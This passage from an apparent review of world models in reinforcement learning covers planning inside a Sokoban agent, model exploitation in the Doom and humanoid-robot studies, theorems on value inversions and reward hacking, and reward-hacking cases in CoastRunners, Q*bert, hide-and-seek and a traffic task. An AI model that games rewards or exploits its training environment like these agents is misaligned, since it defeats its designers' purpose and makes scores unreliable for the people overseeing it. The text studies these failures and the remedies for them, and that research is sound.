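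Lu and colleagues therefore consider one transition at a time. If the agent does well on goals that isolate a particular transition, its policy must encode that transition accurately, even if it gets others wrong. The guarantee is also tighter when δ is small. In a 20-state test at depth 100, the earlier formula allowed an error of about 5.3 points, and the new one about 0.7.

They then tried the idea in a maze with 625 states, again using an agent that planned with an explicit model. When they put a key and a door at transitions that had passed their check, the agent fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When they put a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it, the same agent wandered and often got stuck in loops. The check requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, in advance, which is a serious drawback for anyone supervising an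 agent in an unfamiliar setting. Behaviour alone isn't enough, because Lu and colleagues show that where an agent performs badly, one can always construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would count as competent.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

To find out whether a model-free agent uses its predictions, researchers have to examine its internal computations. The best-studied example plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner is stuck there, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The theorem therefore doesn't cover Sokoban, because it assumes that the agent can always get back to any state.

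The agent is a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has three layers, each laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The agent updates all three layers three times before each move. Training is model-free, yet DRC agents match or beat MuZero at Sokoban, and they solve more puzzles if they get extra time before the first move. Both facts suggest planning, but a good set of habits might also explain them.

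*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for saying that an agent plans. The agent must form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by their predicted consequences, and use those evaluations to guide what it does.

Bush and colleagues began with linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read a fact from a network's internal numbers. For each square, the probes looked for the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The board doesn't show these future moves, and probes with access to the agent's memory did far better than probes that saw only the board. When the researchers drew the probes' readings as arrows, the arrows formed routes from boxes to targets. In some puzzles, an obvious but impossible route appeared first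 and a longer, workable one replaced it. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the arrows matched its later moves more and more closely, as if it were improving its plan while it waited.

A probe can pick up information that the agent never uses, so Bush and colleagues next edited the agent's plans. They built 200 puzzles in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. Without edits, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory of squares on the short route, and the pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. The agent then solved the puzzle by the long route 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the layer they edited. Random patterns of similar size had this effect 28% to 34% of the time. Edits to change the route of a box succeeded less often, 56% to 81% of the time,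 compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

The timing is also consistent with this. Over the first 50 million steps of training, the agent began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could decode its plans well.

### How the plans grow

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another DRC agent of the same size. Each of the 32 numbers per square belongs to a channel, which amounts to a map of the whole board. The researchers inspected all 96 channels across the three layers by hand and classed 59 as path channels. A high value at a square in a "right" path channel, for instance, means that the box or agent will move right from there.

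To test this classification, the researchers erased what a channel had stored from earlier steps but let it recompute its values from the current board. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. The difference in group size might have explained part of the gap, so they also tried 37 path channels chosen at random, and the solve rate still fell by 41.3%. The agent evidently depends on plans it carries over from one move to the next.

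It builds these plans from both ends. When a puzzle begins, the picture of the board activates path channels beside the boxes and targets. Small groups of weights, which Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels, then lengthen each path one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can't continue straight.

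Walls and other obstacles put negative values into the channels. When a path runs into one, the kernels carry the negative value back along the path and erase its last few steps, so another path can form. Bush and colleagues had seen the effect of this process, called backtracking, when one set of arrows replaced another. If two good routes leave the same box, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. A separate set of long-term channels stores moves for later, so that two boxes can cross the same square at different times without their plans getting mixed up.

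These kernels give a model-free agent something like a world model. The kernel for "right" passes activation to the square on the right, where a push to the right would move a box, so the weights learned in model-free training encode part of the game's rules. Taufeeque and colleagues claim to have found only parts of a transition model. That is fair, because they found the effects of moves and the squares that block them, but not a simulator of whole boards.

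The researchers understood the mechanism well enough to alter it. They multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4, which let an agent trained only on boards ten squares wide hold longer paths together and solve a board forty squares wide. They also found that the agent usually takes the shorter route because its two ends meet first, not because the path channels count steps. They used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths.

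### From one game to other agents

One clear example is enough to refute the claim that model-free agents can't plan, but it is little evidence of how many of them do. The conditions in this example also favoured planning. Sokoban is hard to solve without foresight, its rules never change, and the agent that Bush and colleagues studied had practised for 250 million steps. The agent's memory was laid out like the board, which made it easy to represent a route, and its repeated updates gave it time to extend that route. An agent with less computation per move, or one trained on a task it could solve with good habits, might never develop anything similar.

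Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of kernel in four more networks that started from different random weights, so the result isn't a fluke of one training run. But all of these networks had the same architecture and played the same game. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a DRC agent that plays a small version of Pac-Man, and in a ResNet, a different kind of network, that plays Sokoban. They say that whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment "remains unanswered".

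A designer who leaves out the world model to avoid unexpected plans therefore still has to check whether the agent makes them. Watching the agent may not be enough, because plans and good habits can produce the same moves.

### Language models

Agents built on language models resemble the theorem's agents in that people give them goals, as instructions. Richens and colleagues say their class of goals includes instruction-following. So the theorem gives some reason to expect world models in language-model agents that reliably complete long tasks, although these agents work in settings far messier than the finite list of states the theorem assumes.

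Studies of these networks' internals mostly show something weaker than a predictive model of the world. Li and colleagues (2022) recovered the position on an Othello board from the internal activations of a network that had learned only from sequences of moves. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found that language models represent places and times. Richens and colleagues distinguish such representations of a state from the predictive models that their theorem concerns. A network may track every piece's position without predicting what a move would lead to.

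Evidence that networks look ahead comes mainly from small or specialised ones. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found look-ahead in a network that plays chess but, as Bush and colleagues note, did not investigate whether it could plan more widely. Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) reverse-engineered a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that had learned to find paths through tree diagrams. Much of the evidence for large models is behavioural. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason largely through reward, sometimes stops and corrects itself partway through a problem, which Bush and colleagues compare to their Sokoban agent revising a route. The comparison is suggestive, but nobody has traced DeepSeek-R1's self-correction to a mechanism, as Taufeeque and colleagues did for route planning in Sokoban.

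Zhu's suggestion that language models have picked up implicit world models from text is therefore plausible, and there is direct evidence that they track states. How well they predict the effects of actions probably varies widely between domains. If the maze results generalize, an agent's model will be most accurate along the routes the agent already uses successfully, and a new plan that leaves those routes will depend on the model's least reliable parts.

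## When the agent exploits errors in its own world model

An agent can find a shortcut that exists only in its world model. *World Models* (David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, 2018) describes the best-known case, an agent that learned to play part of the video game Doom without practising in the game.

In their task, the agent has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from the far side of a room. It earns one point for each time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps (about a minute), and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each video frame into 64 numbers. A second learned to use the current numbers and the action to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent was about to die. A very small controller, with 1,088 adjustable weights, then practised inside these predictions, while an evolutionary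 algorithm searched for the weights that kept the agent alive longest.

In early runs, the controller found a way of moving that kept the modelled monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it vanish, which doesn't work in the real game. Finding behaviour that scores well in a faulty world model but badly in reality is called model exploitation.

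The set-up made exploitation easy because the model had learned only from random play and didn't even reproduce the exact number of monsters. The controller also received the model's internal state as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. The search could therefore find movements that manipulated the simulation directly.

### The temperature setting

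The model gives probabilities for several possible next frames, and the simulation draws one of them. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is. Near zero, the simulation almost always draws the most likely frame. At high temperatures, unlikely frames come up more often, so fireballs fly erratically and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each in 100 real games.

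| Temperature | Average score in the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |
| Best earlier leaderboard entry | – | 820 |

At a temperature of 0.10, the controller survived almost indefinitely in the model but did no better than random play in the real game. At that temperature the simulation never draws the outcome in which a monster fires, so no fireballs appear whatever the agent does, and the controller has nothing to learn from. It survives without having to exploit the model's errors, whereas the fireball-extinguishing movements were an exploit that the search had to find. Both failures produce a high score in the model and a low one in the real game, so a designer can't tell from the scores alone which has happened.

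With the model's randomness set to 1.15, the model was harder than the real game, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in the model, although its scores varied widely from game to game. Randomness helps because a trick that depends on one precise response from the model stops working when the response varies. But Ha and Schmidhuber could identify 1.15 as the best setting only by playing the real game, because the controller's scores in the model were highest at 0.10.

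### Why optimization finds the errors

A planner tends to choose plans that its model overestimates, so model errors do more harm than they would if the agent only ran into them by chance. Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that would each really earn 5 points, and its model misjudges every plan by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The planner picks the plan with the highest predicted return, which is the one the model overestimates most. On average, the predicted return for that plan is about 7.5 points, but it still earns 5. With 10,000 plans to choose from, the average prediction for the chosen plan rises to nearly 9. A more thorough search therefore makes the prediction for the chosen plan less reliable, even though the model is no worse.

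The same selection weakens LeCun's guardrails against unsafe plans. When a planner searches through thousands of plans for one that passes the guardrail, a prediction error that hides some of a plan's harm makes the planner more likely to pick that plan.

Real errors are also less evenly spread than in this example. As with MuZero, they tend to be largest where training data are sparse, and searching for unusually high returns tends to lead the agent there. Ha and Schmidhuber say this is the usual reason a policy does well in the model but fails outside it.

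Some world models overestimate how well the agent's actions will work from the start. If the training data show only one action in each situation, a model can fit them perfectly without learning what a different action would have done. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested for this by altering successful robot demonstrations, for example by weakening the grip or releasing an object too early, and running the altered actions to see which ones failed. On one set of simulated tasks, a published world model gave 79% of the 484 failing sequences a value above the midpoint of its success scale. It was also no better than chance at rating a successful sequence above a failing one. A planner that relied on these values could therefore choose actions that drop the object.

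More data doesn't fix every error either. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) points out that many models learn to minimize the distance between predicted and actual observations, often pixel by pixel. By that measure, a predicted frame that omits a fireball is very close to the correct one, even though the fireball could kill the agent. *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), the conference version of the Doom study, describes a similar mismatch. Its compression network reproduced the brick pattern on Doom's walls in detail but, in a car-racing game, failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered for the task.

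Models like MuZero's, which learn to predict rewards rather than pictures, avoid this problem but have another. In a simple example, a coin toss decides which of two boxes holds a prize, and an agent that looks at the result before choosing always wins. During training, though, the model has to predict the rewards of recorded choices without seeing how the recorded toss came out. A true model simulates its own toss, which disagrees with the recorded one half the time, so its average squared error is 0.5. A false model that puts half a prize in each box is always wrong by half a prize, so its squared error is 0.25. Jiang uses a similar argument to prove that a simplified version of MuZero's training objective can favour a wrong model over the true one, even with unlimited data. An agent that planned with the wrong model would have no reason to look at the toss. The proof requires chance events,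 so it doesn't apply to chess or Go.

### Value inversions

A model can be wrong about many things and still be safe to plan with, as long as it ranks policies in the right order. A value inversion occurs when the model predicts more reward for policy A than for policy B, but B earns more in reality. In the Doom case, A might be the controller that extinguishes fireballs and B one that dodges them.

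Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, call a model exploitable if at least one such pair exists among the policies under consideration. They prove that in environments with finitely many states and actions, almost every imperfect model is exploitable when the range of policies is wide enough. The policies must include an "open set", roughly a policy together with every policy that differs from it by small enough changes in its action probabilities. The theorem excludes models that rank all policies exactly as reality does, and cases where every policy is worth the same.

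The theorem still applies if a designer considers only policies within any fixed margin of the best one, or only nearly deterministic policies, because each of these sets contains an open set of policies.

The proof represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are the action probabilities that can vary freely. At each point, the true return rises fastest in one direction, and the predicted return rises fastest in the same direction or a different one. If the directions differ, some small step raises the predicted return and lowers the true one, so the policies before and after that step form an inversion. The hard part is showing that if the directions coincide throughout an open set, the model must rank all policies correctly, which is the excluded case.

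Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) had already proved the corresponding result for rewards in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compare a true reward with an imperfect substitute, and call the pair hackable if switching from one policy to another can increase the substitute reward while decreasing the true one. On any open set of policies, every such pair is hackable unless both rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them is equal for all policies.

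In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point to its owner. If the designers reward only the attic, the robot ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, which reverses the owner's preference. If they reward the attic and the bedroom, the reward never reverses the owner's preferences as long as the robot simply chooses a set of rooms, but it can when the robot's behavior is random. A robot that cleans only the attic then earns a reward of 1, while one that always cleans the kitchen and also cleans the attic nine times in ten earns 0.9 on average. The owner gets 1 point from the first robot and an average of 1.9 from the second.

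The results for rewards and world models differ when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies, such as the eight possible sets of rooms. For rewards, Skalse and colleagues prove that a safe and informative substitute always exists, even though it ranks some policies differently from the true reward (for instance, by treating two unequal policies as equal). Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues add a minor condition that the original proof had overlooked, and show that the same guarantee fails for world models. A return is a weighted sum of rewards, so designers can adjust a reward until two policies tie without changing the rest of the ranking. Returns depend on the transition probabilities in a more complicated way.

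The claim that exploitation "persists even in finite policy sets" is stronger than its counterexample supports. The counterexample has three policies: one earns reward at every step, one never does, and one earns it in only one of two states. Every possible world model ranks these three correctly, so exploitation is impossible there. The guarantee fails only because no model with a different ranking exists. It remains an open question when a finite list does allow a safe but imperfect model. The question has some practical interest because a company that lets its robot choose among twenty tested routines has a finite list.

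The theorem rules out any proof of safety that rests only on the model being nearly right, but it doesn't establish how much harm an inversion does or whether training will ever reach one. The two policies may differ by only a millionth of a point. Training might never produce either one, or the model may misrank them but still correctly identify the best policy overall. Skalse and colleagues make the same point about rewards, writing that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

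### How far ahead an agent can safely plan

A designer may not care about small inversions. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues therefore ask when a model is free of inversions larger than some tolerance ε, meaning that the model never prefers one policy by more than ε while reality prefers the other by more than ε. The answer depends on the model's error, δ, the largest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states for any state and action. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, no inversion larger than ε can occur as long as the effective horizon is at most

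H(ε, δ) = ½ · [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ]

For ε = 1, a tolerance of one step's maximum reward, this simplifies to 1 + 1/√δ. The safe horizon is then 11 steps for a model error of δ = 0.01 and 101 steps for δ = 0.0001, so planning about ten times as far ahead takes a model a hundred times as accurate. At δ = 0.01, raising ε from 1 to 5 lengthens the safe horizon only from 11 steps to about 25.

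The same error in a world model can lose an agent more reward when its horizon is longer. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it stays upright, and one of its two gaits carries a 1% risk per step of a fall that ends all reward. Its model is almost right but assigns the risk to the wrong gait, so the robot chooses the risky one. At an effective horizon of 11, the safe gait is worth 11 points and the risky one 10, so the robot loses 1 point. At a horizon of 101, the safe gait is worth 101 points and the risky one 50.5, so the robot loses half of what it could have earned.

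Jiang cautions against blaming world models themselves for this growth. The model's error in judging a policy, as a share of the largest possible return, grows in proportion to the horizon, which is about the best that any method learning from single steps can achieve. Popular model-free methods often do worse when they search for the best policy. Jiang suspects that the problems people attribute to compounding usually start with a one-step error that was not small in the sense the theory requires, as with the missing fireball.

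That also makes the formula hard to use as a safety certificate. Since δ is the error in the worst state for the worst action, a single situation that the model gets completely wrong sets δ to 1 and reduces the guaranteed horizon to two steps for ε = 1. To measure δ, one would have to know the true probabilities everywhere, including places the agent has never been. Dreamer 4's horizon of 333 steps would require an error below about nine in a million, which nobody could check in a game the size of Minecraft. Because the formula describes the worst case, many agents will plan well beyond their guaranteed horizon without trouble, and it is more useful as a warning that a longer horizon requires a much better model.

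### A box that moved by itself

The same failure appeared in a robotics laboratory eight years after the Doom study. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) wanted a Unitree G1 humanoid robot to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter video world model on 16.5 hours of data from the robot, then trained a policy entirely inside it.

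The policy found ways to lift the box without grasping it. In one, the robot moved its hand into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance while what the researchers call an "invisible force" pulled the box towards it. The policy exploited these errors even though this world model was far larger than the one for Doom and produced convincing video.

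Amigo and colleagues used the exploits to find the model's weak spots. They ran each exploiting policy on the real robot, where the box stayed on the table, and recorded what happened. They then retrained the world model on the old and new data and used another policy to search for exploits. Seven rounds added 4.4 hours of data, about a quarter of the original amount. People also searched for weak spots by exploring the model with a virtual-reality headset and motion sensors.

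The final policy grasped and lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. A policy that only copied human demonstrations succeeded in 7, so practising in the world model gave only a slight advantage on this task. A policy trained in the same world model with PPO, a standard model-free algorithm, succeeded in 1. These results compare training methods rather than patched and unpatched models, so they don't show how much the patching contributed to the success. In the recorded rollouts, however, the patched model no longer produced the two exploits.

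It is encouraging that the process worked in seven rounds with a modest amount of data, and that the failures were easy to spot because the predicted return was high and the box did not move. But each round required trying a bad policy in the real world. A failed trial is a minor problem when a robot gropes at a box, but a much more serious one when the agent drives a car or manages a power grid.

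An accident can involve a wrong model without being exploitation. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) cites, as a serious instance of model exploitation, a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped beneath it and drove on, dragging the person along. The paper's description shows that the car acted on a false model of its surroundings, but not that optimization had led it to the error. The distinction affects the remedy because, if optimization leads a planner to errors, the planner will exploit another one after engineers fix the first.

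### Making the agent wary of its model

One family of remedies leaves the model as it is and makes the agent trust it less. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual form, which subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from the reward:

adjusted reward = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u is the model's uncertainty about action a in state s, and λ sets how heavily to penalize it. To estimate u, developers typically train several models on the same data and measure how much their predictions disagree. The models usually disagree more where data are scarce. The MOPO algorithm uses this penalty, while MOReL cuts off an imagined future once the disagreement passes a threshold.

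In the courtyard, the gate route had a return of 7 and the flowerbed route 5. Suppose the robot's models agree about the flowerbed but disagree about the gate, with u = 1 for the push that opens it. At λ = 1, the penalty reduces the gate route's value to 6, and the robot still takes it. At λ = 3, the value falls to 4, and the robot takes the flowerbed route instead. The penalty is the same whether the gate really opens or the models wrongly predict that it will, so it discourages real discoveries as well as exploits. This may be acceptable to a designer who wants a predictable agent. However, the penalty doesn't protect the flowers, because they lie on the familiar route, where the models agree.

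*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) shows the trade-off of penalizing uncertainty, using a simulated four-legged robot. Without a penalty, the policy earned more imagined reward but visited more states where the world model was uncertain. A stronger penalty lowered the imagined reward but brought imagined performance closer to performance in the simulator. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) argues that agents can learn from fixed data over long horizons without such penalties, so it is disputed whether they are necessary.

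The penalty also fails when a model is wrong and confident. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) notes that inaccurate uncertainty estimates often lead to worse performance and weak generalization. Amigo and colleagues measured this overconfidence in a smaller world model that they used alongside the large one. The spread of its predictions was only about a quarter of its error, compared with two thirds for the large model. Policies trained with the small model alone failed every attempt at all three tasks on real robots.

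Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, take a different approach to the same problem. They train a separate network to recognize unreliable video. During its training, the network sees predicted clips along with scores for how well each one matched the real recording in appearance, depth and motion, and how good the image looked. It then gives each new imagined clip a hallucination score H between 0 and 1, and the agent receives

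adjusted reward = (1 − αH) · R

where R is the original reward and α sets the strength of the correction. With α = 0.3, a success in a badly hallucinated clip (H = 0.8) still earns 76% of its reward. With α = 1 it earns 20%. The correction makes a hallucinated success less attractive than a realistic one, but it remains better than a failure, so an agent that can't yet succeed honestly still has some incentive to exploit the model.

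In simulated manipulation tasks, the method raised the average success rate from 48.7% for the starting policy to 63.7%. The best competing method that practised in a world model reached 60.9%. On two tasks with a real G1 robot, successes rose from 27 to 32 in 40 attempts (67.5% to 80%), but chance could account for much of the difference. The best α was 0.3 for two groups of simulated tasks and 1 for the third. Designers have to tune α, like the temperature in Doom, by checking results outside the model.

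### Repairing the model

The alternative is to correct the predictions, and recent experiments on real robots suggest that the gains can be large. In *GroundedDream* (2026), a starting policy succeeded in 31% of attempts over four tasks. Practice in an uncorrected world model raised this to 39%, and practice in a model aligned more closely with real physical dynamics raised it to 51%. An uncorrected model can therefore still be useful for practice. For each task, both models used the same 80 recorded trajectories. *A Case of Mistaken Identity* (2026) reports a bigger difference, from 46% with the original model to 76.5% with a repaired one, over 200 trials of each policy. The result is more credible because the operator did not know which policy was running. The gap was widest on a two-step task, where success rose from 14% to 62%.

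The type of repair data matters as well as the amount. Xu and colleagues retrained their world models on altered demonstrations whose outcomes they had checked by running them. On the tasks described earlier, the share of failures that the model rated as likely successes fell from about 80% to between 30% and 43%, depending on the training run. The altered demonstrations opened a gap of 0.124 between the average values of successful and failing actions, compared with 0.014 for the same number of failures per task from a policy's own attempts. An altered demonstration starts from the same situation as a success and differs in the action, so it isolates the action's effect. This suggests that Amigo and colleagues might have needed fewer rounds if they had paired each failed exploit with a successful grasp from the same position, though nobody has tested this.

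A world model that rates fewer failures as likely successes has not necessarily been repaired, because it may be rating almost everything as a failure. On another set of tasks, the unrepaired model of Xu and colleagues rated only 2.5% of failures as likely successes, but it also rated over 99% of successes as likely failures. A designer therefore has to check that the model separates good actions from bad ones. Better separation did not make the robot more successful in their simulated tests, where it already completed more than 96% of its tasks.

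Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy propose a way to repair the world model without further trials in the real world. A person looks at two imagined transitions and picks the more physically plausible one. Training then adjusts the model to assign a higher probability to the chosen transition than to the rejected one. The person must not judge by success, because people asked which path through a maze is better may pick the one that reaches the goal sooner by passing through a wall, and their answers would reinforce the exploit.

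A comparison carries much less information than a recorded transition, because it doesn't specify what should have happened. In small puzzle environments, the method needed about a million comparisons to match the accuracy of a model trained on 1,000 real transitions. RENEW, the improved version, starts from a model that already works fairly well and collects comparisons mainly for situations where several copies of the model make different predictions. With 1,600 comparisons, it raised the share of correctly predicted transitions in mazes as follows.

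| Maze size | Before repair | Comparisons spread evenly | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

The answers came from a program that knew the true rules of each maze, so the effect of mistaken or inconsistent human judgements is unknown. The tests measured the model's accuracy but not whether an agent practising in it found fewer exploits. RENEW looks for errors where copies of the model disagree, so it will generate few questions about an error that all the copies make. Uncertainty penalties also tend to miss such errors.

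When a failed trial would do little harm, correcting the world model with real data is the best-supported fix, because the agent's own search shows where the model may be wrong and real trials show what happens there. Designers have to rely on penalties, human judgement and shorter planning horizons if a failure could be disastrous, and all of these leave some errors in place. A better model also doesn't fix a faulty reward. When Amigo and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to push a cube into a goal, one PPO policy learned to repeatedly approach the cube and back away, because each approach earned a point.

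## When the reward has a loophole: games and coding tasks

The four-legged robot's behaviour is an example of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. The theorem by Skalse and colleagues shows that almost any imperfect reward makes this possible, but not how often agents do it. The best-known examples come from games.

### A boat that never finished the race

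In the video game CoastRunners, players race boats and try to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the others. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and trained an agent to increase it (*Faulty reward functions in the wild*, 2016).

The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. The agent still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than it could have by completing the course normally.

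Discounting helps to explain why a loop can be worth more than a finish line. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that one lap of the lagoon takes 10 steps and earns 3 points. Circling forever then has a return of

3 + 3γ¹⁰ + 3γ²⁰ + … = 3 / (1 − γ¹⁰)

which is about 31 points for γ = 0.99 and about 301 for γ = 0.999. Even if the finish line were right in front of the boat, crossing it and ending the game would have to earn more than that to be the better choice. Lengthening the horizon, which would help an agent plan a whole race, also makes the lagoon about ten times as attractive.

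OpenAI does not name the learning algorithm or mention a world model, and the behaviour doesn't require one. If an agent hits a few targets by accident while turning, it scores points, and training makes that turn more likely. The difficulty was more in specifying the goal than in predicting the behaviour, since anyone who had studied where the targets were and how they reappeared could have worked out the loop.

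The company suggested letting the agent learn from human demonstrations, having people rate its play, or inferring a "common sense" reward from many similar games. It saw problems with the last idea, because an agent that learned from racing games that driving off the road brings only a small penalty might apply the same lesson where the consequences were much more serious.

### A million points from a bug

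In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes and completes a level by changing the colour of each one while avoiding enemies. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained networks to play it from the screen image, with the game score as the reward. Their method, an evolution strategy, is among the simplest ways to train by reward and uses neither a world model nor a value function. In each round, they made 798 randomly altered versions of a network with 1.7 million weights, let each one play, and combined the 50 highest scorers into the starting point for the next round.

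One of the trained networks completed the first level and then hopped from platform to platform, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers did not know, the platforms began to blink and the score climbed to nearly a million, but the game did not move on to the second level.

The three longest training runs produced networks that averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points over 30 test games each. The first average is misleading because the network triggered the bug in only 8 games and scored low in the other 22. Its weights were the same in every game and only the starting conditions varied, so it had probably learned a pattern of moves that sometimes triggered the bug, rather than how the bug worked.

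Chrabaszcz and colleagues also found a network that no longer played to complete the level. It waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the pyramid, and the enemy followed. The network lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new one, so it could repeat the trick over and over.

The same method did badly at Seaquest, a submarine game. Most of its networks kept the submarine at the bottom of the sea, shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. Yet the method had found a bug worth a million points, which suggests that finding some loopholes takes many attempts and some luck, but little understanding.

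### Hide-and-seek

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers into a simulated space with walls, boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place. At each step the hiders got +1 if all were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers got the opposite. Neither team got a direct reward for using the boxes or ramps. For the first 40% of each 240-step game, the seekers could not move and neither team got any reward.

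The researchers wanted to see whether competition alone would produce complex behaviour, and it did.

| Games played (approx.) | New behaviour |
|---|---|
| Start | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them |
| 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them |
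| 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the shelter on top of a box |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before building |

Baker and colleagues had expected the defence against ramps to be the last stage, so they were surprised when seekers began to "surf" on boxes. An agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulation allowed this whether or not the agent was touching the ground. A seeker could therefore climb a locked ramp onto a box, grab the box and move with it. OpenAI's own account, *Emergent tool use*, says that its researchers did not know the environment supported some of the agents' strategies.

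Packt Hub, a technology site, lists other exploits. Some hiders used a flaw in the contact physics to remove the ramps from the play area. Some seekers ran at a wall with a ramp at just the right angle and launched themselves into the air. When there was no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally took a box and ran away with it endlessly. The designers responded by deducting 10 points from agents that went too far outside.

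The scores show little about what the agents have learned, because each team gains what the other loses. A game has 144 scoring steps, so a team's total before penalties lies between −144 and +144, whatever tricks it has learned. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams ran out of time to lock them all. To follow the agents' behavior, the researchers had to measure how far boxes and ramps moved and count how many were locked at the end.

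Whether surfing counts as reward hacking is debatable. The reward fairly represented the goal of hide-and-seek, and a surfing seeker does find the hiders. The flaw was in the simulated physics, as it was when the Doom agent extinguished fireballs, but people wrote this simulation and the agents never had to perform outside it. The trick would fail on a real robot. The researchers also hoped for inventive strategies, so surfing arguably served their purpose, unlike running off with a box.

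The agents had no explicit world model. Each had a policy network and a second network that estimated future return. PPO, a model-free algorithm, trained both. The agents might have built a model implicitly, but the evidence for that is weak. In one test, boxes moved out of sight behind a wall and the network had to remember how many had gone each way. Networks trained on hide-and-seek did slightly worse at this than networks trained only to explore.

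### Loopholes without a world model

These three games show that agents exploit rewards and simulators. They are not evidence that world models are to blame, since the Q*bert and hide-and-seek agents had no built-in world model and OpenAI mentions none for the boat. Leaving out the world model therefore gives a designer little protection against loopholes.

Whether a world model would have made things worse probably depends on the loophole. Targets in the lagoon reappear, and a planner that had learned this simple regularity could work out the value of circling before it had completed a lap. But nothing in ordinary Q*bert play would lead a model trained on it to predict that an odd pattern of hops is worth a million points, so a planner relying on that model would have to find the bug by accident, as the evolved network did. A direct test would give the same faulty reward to agents with and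 without a world model, but none of these experiments did this.

They also can't show how common reward hacking is, because people publish the strange cases and forget the agents that simply finished the race.

### Whether more capable agents exploit more

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied the problem systematically in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks (controlling traffic, setting restrictions in an epidemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing the Atari game Riverraid). Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced a goal with a related measure, and one measured the right thing in too small an area. The researchers trained agents on the faulty rewards and tracked a "true" reward that they did not give the agents. They then made the agents more capable, mainly by enlarging their networks.

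In one traffic task, the designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. The agent controlled a car that had to merge from a slip road onto a busy highway. Agents with smaller networks merged and slowed the other cars a little, while those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road and left it there.

For example, suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one waiting to join. If it merges, all 21 travel at 25 metres per second. If it stays put, the other 20 travel at 30 and the average speed, counting the stationary car, is 28.6, so the reward is higher. But over a kilometre of road, merging gives every driver a journey of 40 seconds. If the last car waits ten minutes instead, the other 20 drivers take 33 seconds each, but the average journey time rises to about 60 seconds.

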